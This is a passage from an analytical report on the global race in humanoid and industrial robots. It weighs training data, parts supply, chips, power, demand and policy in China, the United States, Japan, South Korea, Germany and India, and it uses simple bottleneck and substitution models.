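Batteries provide some evidence that a cost lead can grow. Battery packs were 30% cheaper in China than in North America in 2025, up from 20% in 2022, according to IEA figures in Human Progress' *Battery prices fall as manufacturing efficiency continues improving*. The gap with Europe grew from 25% to 35%. Part of the difference may be due to Chinese carmakers favouring a cheaper cell chemistry.

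A humanoid maker's hardware advantage may not last long. Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI* reports that robots at a Beijing competition in August 2026 were becoming cheaper and more alike, so their makers increasingly compete on the AI models that control them.

### Do more robots mean better training data?

Chatbot developers could start with the huge amount of text already online. Robot developers need recordings that match camera images with joint movements, and hardly any existed. To make one, somebody usually has to steer a robot through a task, then put the objects back and start again. Robot recordings are also so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, according to the survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026).

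Larger datasets improve robots, but slowly. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tested GO-1, a robot model, after training it on different numbers of demonstrations. Its average score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.28 without this training, 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. The tenfold increase from 100,000 to a million demonstrations cut the gap to a perfect score by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42. If that pattern continued, halving the remaining gap would take about a thousand times as much data, or a billion demonstrations.

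Precise work needs even more. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied robots inserting pegs, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, and found that the data needed for a given success rate follow a simple rule:

log(amount of data) = a + b ÷ (allowed error − c)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the task and the success rate, and c is the finest precision the system can reach. If c is 1 mm and tightening the allowed error from 5 mm to 3 mm multiplies the data needed by ten, tightening it further to 2 mm would multiply it by another hundred. At some point, lowering c with a better gripper or camera is cheaper than making more recordings.

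A larger fleet would be a lasting advantage if robots at work supplied these data, but there is little direct evidence that they do. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing research mostly measures how robots improve through training before deployment or extra computation during a task, not how deployed robots build skills from their own experience. A robot that plugs in the same connector all day produces thousands of nearly identical recordings. The rare failures can make it more reliable at that job, but they teach it little about folding towels. Most of China's 2 million industrial robots repeat programmed paths, so their data are even less useful.

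China has therefore built training centres, where people steer robots through many tasks. According to The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*, up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026, or about 13,000, may have gone to such centres. That share is consistent with research firms' counts of shipments, but if the industry ministry was right that China made more than 40,000, the centres took only about a third. Local governments pay for many of the robots and sell the recordings back to the companies.

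The Economist also cites an estimate that a robot able to do a wide variety of daily tasks would need 100 million hours of training. If 13,000 robots each recorded five useful hours a day, 250 days a year, collecting that much would take them about six years. China could reach that total sooner by building more centres, though an hour of varied tasks is far more useful than an hour of repetition.

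People wearing cameras can collect training data much faster than robots can. If 100,000 workers wore cameras for four hours a day, they would produce 100 million hours of video in 250 working days. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots performed better the more first-person human video their model had learned from, with no sign of diminishing returns in the range tested. Figure's robots also did far better in home trials after training on a dataset of human behaviour. However, video does not record how hard a hand presses, and the *EgoScale* model needed further training before its skills transferred to robots.

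If human video turns out to be the best source of training data, a large robot fleet matters less than a large number of people willing to wear cameras. China would still have an advantage because it has more than 100 million manufacturing employees. The Economist's *China is spending big* describes vendors of wearable recording gear who hope young people will use it at home as a part-time job. But India could collect such video too, and American companies could buy it abroad.

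Simulation further reduces the advantage of having the most robots, because virtual robots require chips instead of factories. It works best for walking. In one experiment listed in *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, researchers trained a walking model on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, and adding new bodies helped the model more than adding data from existing ones. Gripping soft or slippery objects is harder to simulate accurately.

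### Robots that build robots

A lead in robots would reinforce itself most strongly if robots could make more robots. A factory today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture the people to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this limit would disappear once AI could replace human guidance and robots could replace manual labor. In Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion*, AI first makes human workers more productive by directing them, and robots later replace them. With present technology, fully automated factories could then double in number about once a year.

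In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do. Robots would then be one more product of the economy, and their owners could invest output in new factories, mines and robots. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

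| Estimate | Assumption | Time for output or factories to double |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | owners reinvest all output | about 1 year |
| Binder | same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Binder | owners reinvest half | 20 months |
| Binder | no fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | illustrative growth of 75% every two years | about 2.5 years |

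Binder expects a slower start. The economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them, so total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years. He thinks minerals would not be a serious limit, since mining is only about 1% of output, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times larger.

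Binder reasons that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds only if those workers can learn the remaining work. If it were precision grinding or repairing machine tools, most of them would need years of training.

Denain and Rivière forecast how many humanoids the world could make by ordinary methods, without robots building robots. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take less than a year. They estimate that the present supply of precision gearboxes would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year.

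Replacing assembly workers with robots would probably not speed up robot production much at first. By their estimate, factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 workers, and a country could hire that many people. To speed up production substantially, robots would have to help make gearboxes, build machine tools and put up factories, which are much harder jobs than putting finished joints together. Industrial arms already help make other robots, yet at recent growth rates world production of arms takes about eight years to double.

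If such growth began, starting early would matter a great deal. Binder notes that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A follower that then grew at the same speed would stay at a quarter of the leader's output. A large existing stock of robots would matter less than it seems. A country with one ninth of its rival's robots could catch up in just over three years if it doubled its stock every year while the rival added none.

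### Overcapacity and price wars

For now, Chinese companies are struggling to find enough customers for the robots they can make. In November 2025 Li Chao, an official at China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in the humanoid robot industry, which had more than 150 makers, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025). Goldman Sachs had warned that production was growing without actual orders. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) said officials rarely express such concern.

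Worries about demand persisted as output grew. Robot makers reported thousands of orders from government and private businesses in June 2026, but AsiaOne's *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026) described finding enough buyers as the hard part. Chatham House's *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?* (Kynge, 2026) reports that Unitree's stock market debut increased fears that Beijing's ambitions exceed demand. Kynge expects those fears to last until humanoids have a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) argues that the hype distracts from a broader weakness, which is that China is slow to spread AI through its economy.

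Having so many makers also weakens the learning curve. If 150 companies had split an output of 13,000 robots equally, each would have made fewer than 90. Shared suppliers can still learn from everyone's orders, but each company has to work out its own assembly and testing. When companies cut prices to survive a price war, the lower prices don't prove that their costs have fallen.

Kevin Xu of the investment firm Interconnected Capital is certain that the industry will consolidate, according to SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*. Consolidation would not necessarily end China's lead, because machines and experienced engineers can move to the surviving companies when others fail. The number of Chinese battery makers, for example, tripled in two years and peaked at 217 in 2016, according to IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026). Two Chinese companies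 now make more than half of the world's batteries.

But battery makers had a growing market. Sales of electric cars in China rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016, helped by subsidies, and the IEA thinks this demand may have mattered more than any other government support. Companies expanded to meet orders instead of hoping lower prices would eventually create them. China started with public purchases, including electric buses for the 2008 Olympics, just as local governments now buy humanoids. But a bus carries passengers from its first day, while a humanoid in a training centre produces only data. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says the industry's next test is making robots reliable and cheap enough to justify mass production.

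### Japan led first

Greeven (2026), in *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots*, argues that China can repeat its electric-car success with robots because of its manufacturing lead, its open-source AI models and the world's largest training ground. But early leaders in batteries lost their lead. Japanese companies brought lithium-ion batteries to market in 1991, South Korea's Samsung overtook Japan's Panasonic as the largest producer in 2011, and China now makes 85% of the world's supply.

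The learning curve helps explain why Japan's early experience did not protect it. World demand for batteries grew almost 1,000-fold between 2000 and 2025, or about ten doublings. Phones and then cars created markets so much larger than the old ones that a newcomer could soon have more experience than the pioneers.

China also kept foreign batteries out at the right moment. From 2015 to 2019 it subsidized electric cars only if their batteries came from approved suppliers, all Chinese. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the policy would have harmed China on balance if it had started five years later, when experience no longer cut costs as quickly. The American ban on new foreign robots also comes early, but the United States has not added large subsidies for buyers.

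Japan's lead in industrial robots lasted for decades and then faded. World production of robot arms had levelled off before China's expanding factories started a new wave of growth in the 2010s, according to Denain and Rivière. Japan's share of production fell by almost half between 2015 and 2024, and China now has about 4.5 times as many robots at work as Japan, according to the IFR. Japanese companies kept their lead longer in precision gears, where experience is harder to copy, than in complete robots.

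China could lose its lead in humanoids too if the first large market for useful ones develops in high-wage countries that exclude Chinese robots. Its head start is still small compared with the orders that might follow. Hyundai's plan for 25,000 Atlas robots alone exceeds any count of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025.

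## How do the factors combine, and which one limits each country?

A government with limited money has to decide whether to spend it on parts, chips, power or customers. The right choice depends partly on whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another.

### Two models and one invented country

In the bottleneck model, the number of robots a country puts to work in a year is the smallest of four quantities:

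yearly deployment = min(parts, chips, power, jobs)

Parts, chips and power are each measured by the number of new robots they would allow. Jobs are the openings where a robot would pay for itself, be legal and be accepted by the workforce.

In the substitution model, strength in one factor partly makes up for weakness in another. Cheap parts, for example, lower a robot's price, so it pays for itself in more jobs. A common formula of this kind multiplies the changes together:

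new deployment = old deployment × p^0.3 × c^0.1 × e^0.1 × j^0.5

Here p, c, e and j are the multiples by which parts, chips, electricity and jobs increase. The exponents are invented weights. Doubling the supply of parts multiplies deployment by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

Suppose a country can get parts for 80,000 robots a year, chips for 200,000 and power for 2 million, but has suitable jobs for only 20,000, so it deploys 20,000 a year.

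| What the government achieves | Deployment, bottleneck model | Deployment, substitution model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the parts | 20,000 | 24,600 |
| Twice the chips | 20,000 | 21,400 |
| Twice the power | 20,000 | 21,400 |
| 50% more jobs | 30,000 | 24,500 |
| Five times the jobs | 80,000 | 44,700 |

Under the bottleneck model, the government should spend everything on increasing the number of suitable jobs, perhaps by finishing a safety standard or helping factories with installation. A new gear factory would not help until the country had more than 80,000 suitable jobs. Under the substitution model, doubling the parts helps as much as increasing suitable jobs by 50%, so the government should choose whichever is cheaper.

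The bottleneck model is more realistic over a single year, because a robot can't work without an elbow gearbox, however cheap its computer is. Over several years the factors affect one another more. High wages already make up for expensive parts in the United States, where a factory can justify paying several times as much for a humanoid as a Chinese factory can. But cheap hardware can't make up for a legal ban. A planner could therefore apply the bottleneck model to each year separately, with new estimates of the four factors.

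The word "jobs" covers two different problems. A robot may be too slow or unreliable to pay for itself, or it may be good enough but a union, regulator or cautious manager keeps it out. Better AI solves only the first problem.

### Do countries that make parts install more robots?

When trade is open, a country needs access to robot parts but not factories to make them, because it can import the parts or buy complete robots instead. VerWey finds that no country has a complete robot supply chain of its own.

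In 2025, industrial robot installations rose in the United States and fell in Japan and Germany, even though those two countries are much stronger in robot components.

This is a rough test. Japan has fewer factory workers than the United States but still installed more robots per worker in 2025. Installations in a single year also depend heavily on when carmakers build new plants. But a longer period gives a similar result. According to the IFR, German installations grew by an average of only 2% a year between 2020 and 2025, while Indian installations grew by 27%, although India is not among the leading parts producers in McKinsey's figures.

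The test shows that a country can use many robots without making the parts. It does not show that parts are unimportant, because factories could buy industrial robots fairly easily in 2025. Foreign suppliers' sales in China grew strongly that year, which would have been difficult if they had been short of gears. If exporters stopped selling robots, American factories would soon be affected, because the United States makes few of its own.

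### What limits each country now

Customers for humanoid robots seem to be scarcer than the robots. Whatever is scarcest usually becomes more expensive or has a waiting list, and humanoids are becoming cheaper. The average price of Kuavo, a full-size model from the Chinese company Leju, fell by 26% in 2025 to about $46,000, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Daily Observer's *Humanoid robots aren't ready to take jobs yet* (2026). Renting a dancing robot in China now costs $440 to $600 a day, whereas a year earlier it cost about $1,500.

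Humanoid shipments more than tripled even though Nvidia's robot computers have become more expensive, so chips are not yet the limiting factor. Parts are the most likely next constraint because the waits for precision grinding are long.

The table gives the likely binding constraint in each country. "Ability" means how fast and reliably robots work without human help.

| Country | Industrial robots | Confidence | Humanoids | Confidence |
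|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | jobs that pay at Chinese wages | fairly high | ability | high |
| United States | cost and difficulty of installation | medium | ability, then supply of robots | medium |
| Japan | investment in factories at home | fairly high | lack of finished products | medium |
| South Korea | investment in new production lines | fairly high | ability, then union consent | medium |
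| Germany | investment, especially by carmakers | fairly high | AI and complete robots | fairly low |
| India | low wages | medium | low wages | fairly high |

The clearest evidence on humanoids comes from China. A staff member at a state-backed training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, told Reuters that the robots worked at 20% of a person's speed or output, but might catch up in two to three years. A beginner may need 300 attempts to steer a robot through one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50.

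Factories are expanding much faster than the robots are improving. The parts supplier Lingyi iTech took a Beijing plant from planning to production in four months. The plant has an initial target of 10,000 robots a year and a target of 500,000 by 2030.

Public bodies in China spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. The Reuters investigation concludes that government purchases and subsidies have created the demand so far, which may overstate their role. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese humanoid market to reach $2 billion in 2026, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). If a little under half of those sales came in the first half, direct public purchases accounted for about a quarter of that period's sales. Counting subsidies to private buyers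 would raise the government's share, but companies that rent out robots for shows are also real customers.

China can buy industrial robots from its own makers or from foreign ones, so supply does not limit it. But low wages lengthen a robot's payback period, so the number of jobs worth automating depends on subsidies and on how cheaply Chinese engineers can install the robots.

In the United States, industrial robots pay for themselves much sooner, and factories can import them. If factories still don't buy more, it is probably because they lack people to install and program the robots, and because they produce in batches too small to automate easily. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, so confidence in this explanation is medium.

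American humanoid makers face shortages of proven capability and manufacturing capacity at nearly the same time. No American company has published results showing that its humanoid can do half a person's work for weeks with little help. If an American humanoid could do this, factories would probably want far more of them than American companies can make, and the import ban would keep new Chinese models from filling the gap.

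Japan, Germany and South Korea can easily get industrial robots but are building too few new production lines to put them in. The IFR expects Japanese demand to grow slightly and thinks a major recovery is unlikely soon. South Korean installations have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019, but the IFR thinks they could rise in 2027, when new car industry investments take effect. VerWey attributes South Korea's high robot use to economic pressure rather than government orders, which also suggests companies' investment plans matter most.

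These countries face different obstacles to humanoids. Sun (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that companies in Japan, the United States and elsewhere were still mostly working on prototypes. Germany has excellent suppliers, but *Europe Is Falling Behind in General-Purpose Robotics* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) argues that Europe needs better conditions for making complete AI-powered robots. South Korea's wages are high enough to justify an expensive robot. If Atlas becomes as fast as Hyundai hopes, the union's consent could become the main limit there.

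In India, low wages make robots hard to justify. If a factory worker costs $4,000 a year, a robot arm that replaces two workers saves $8,000 a year, so a $50,000 installation takes more than six years to pay for itself. Indian companies probably buy many robots for precision and consistent quality rather than to save wages. Under a two-year payback rule, a humanoid that works one shift as fast as a person would be worth at most $8,000, which is less than even Unitree's small G1 costs.

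### Hardware, AI or deployment?

Analysts disagree about which factor will decide the race, though mostly in the case of humanoids. Each view implies a different prediction for 2027 and 2028.

McKinsey emphasises hardware. It considers the question of whether humanoids will work largely settled and focuses on whether companies can make them cheaply, quickly and reliably enough. It treats computing as a problem of integrating chips with safety software rather than obtaining enough chips. Morgan Stanley likewise expects China's supply chain and state support to help the country catch up with leading American designers once mass production begins. The bank compares humanoids to electric cars but also warns of overcapacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

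If hardware decides the race, shipments should keep rising as prices fall, and China's lead should grow. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and 446,000 in 2030. Growth at a constant rate would mean about 86,000 in 2027 and 150,000 in 2028. The bank has underestimated shipments before. It started 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 for the year and has raised it twice, as The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) also reports.

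Hardware does not seem to be holding humanoids back today, since prices are falling and there is spare capacity. But it could still decide the race, because parts factories take years to build and a country that waits to invest until robots are clever enough will be late.

Others think AI is the main obstacle. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working". In August 2026 a Chinese humanoid, Tiangong, ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots in car factories can do only simple assembly, work more slowly than people, and need retraining for each new task. AI models may also fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes.

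Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT was at least two to three years away and could take ten. He also told investors before Unitree's stock market debut that large-scale factory use would take time. But by 10 November, according to a Morgan Stanley note, he expected the turning point as early as 2027 or 2028. Morgan Stanley has also become more hopeful. In its note of 25 November, it expects humanoids in selected commercial jobs in 2027, partly because of stronger AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The bank considers widespread use some way off, according to webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026).

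If AI is the deciding factor, most humanoids will keep going to shows, laboratories and training centres until robots can handle a new task without weeks of retraining. Demand would then rise quickly, first in countries with high wages. American companies might benefit most, because they have more money for AI. The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* cites private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. However, much of that money went into language models. The article argues that the advantage will go to whichever country combines good models with the ability to build and deploy machines.

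In *The Deployment Gap*, published by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Sunny Cheung treats deployment as the central factor. He describes a cycle in which robots at work produce data, the data improve the robots, and better robots are less risky to buy. China's June programme aims to identify more than 100 valuable uses by the end of 2026 and then copy the successful ones across many workplaces. Cheung argues that American startups get stuck between research and mass production because small trials bring in too little data and too few orders. He wants US agencies to become early buyers of robots for dangerous jobs such as nuclear maintenance and disaster response.

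On this view, robots should improve fastest over the next two years in the workplaces China has organised, and those improvements should spread to similar sites. One promising customer is State Grid, a Chinese power company that plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs. State media say each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. If so, the company could pay at least $148,000 per machine and recover the money in two years, even at Chinese wages.

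Deployment produces useful data only if the robots do varied work. The Liuzhou centre has no clear path to profit, and its data sell for low prices. According to the Reuters investigation, the industry has about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data, 0.5% of the 100 million hours it may need.

Buyers' opinions support the AI view for now. In Morgan Stanley's November 2026 survey, 64% of companies said they might adopt humanoids within three years, slightly more than in 2025. But only 18% of potential buyers were satisfied with the robots' performance, down from 23%, and companies had postponed their plans by about a year on average. Companies seem willing to use humanoids but unimpressed by the ones on sale. Falling prices may also encourage them to wait.

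The share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses helps test all three views. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research found that factories and warehouses received about 18% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. It expects service and industrial jobs to become the main source of growth within five years. If total shipments triple by 2028 but the factory and warehouse share stays below 20%, cheap hardware will not have been enough. If the share rises mainly because of sites that already have many robots, Cheung's argument will look stronger.

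### What would change the order?

The table covers only humanoids and ranks the four quantities in the bottleneck model from scarcest to most plentiful. "Jobs" covers both what the robots are able to do and how willing people are to use them. The rankings are judgements, and the last row is the least certain.

| Situation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | jobs, parts, chips, power | jobs, parts, chips, power |
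| Trade closes | parts, jobs, chips, power | jobs, chips, parts, power |
| Robot AI improves quickly | parts, jobs, chips, power | parts, chips, jobs, power |
| Hundreds of millions of robots | parts, power, jobs, chips | jobs, parts, chips, power |

If trade between China and the United States stopped completely, the first problem for American robot makers would be a lack of parts. The investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a humanoid's parts cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and nearly $130,000 from others.

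Suppose the robot sold for the cost of its parts and did half a person's work on each of two shifts in Georgia. At $46,000 it would pay for itself in about eight months, and at $130,000 in just under two years. If one attendant looked after ten of the $130,000 robots on each shift, payback would take about two and a half years, too long for many factories. A shortage of parts would also reduce the number of jobs worth automating, as the substitution model predicts.

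Even $130,000 would be too low a figure if no one outside China could supply enough magnets. Morgan Stanley believes China can use its control of rare earths to "dial the output of the Western manufacturing complex", according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley*. China would have plenty of magnets but no new Nvidia modules, and it would have fewer of the best Japanese gears if Japan joined the restrictions. The loss would matter less at first because China's humanoids lack useful work.

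Rapid progress in AI would make parts scarce in both countries. A humanoid that matched a person's speed around the clock would pay for itself even at Chinese wages. If robots that fast could do the jobs of 2% of China's 105 million manufacturing employees, and each robot worked two shifts, factories would need about a million of them. The world's current supply of precision gearboxes is enough for only about half that many robots a year. China would have the advantage because it could expand production fastest, even if an American company had made the breakthrough. In the United States, unions and the lack of safety standards would also matter more once robots were good enough to replace people.

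Energy would become important if fleets grew to hundreds of millions of robots, and more so in the United States than in China. Morgan Stanley expects a billion humanoids worldwide by 2050, about 302 million of them in China. If China's robots each drew 500 W for 20 hours a day, they would use about 1,100 TWh a year. That is 10% of China's electricity use in 2025, or a little over two years of growth at that year's pace. The same number of robots in the United States would use 24% of American electricity, or about 12 years of growth.

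The supply of materials would have to grow even faster than the supply of power. If each robot lasted ten years, keeping a billion at work would require 100 million new ones a year. At 3 kg of magnets per robot, they would need 300,000 tonnes of magnets a year, up to twice the world's current output.

China's 302 million robots would also outnumber its current manufacturing workers by almost three to one. Most would therefore have to work outside factories, in places such as homes, shops and hospitals, where the public would have much more say over whether to accept them.
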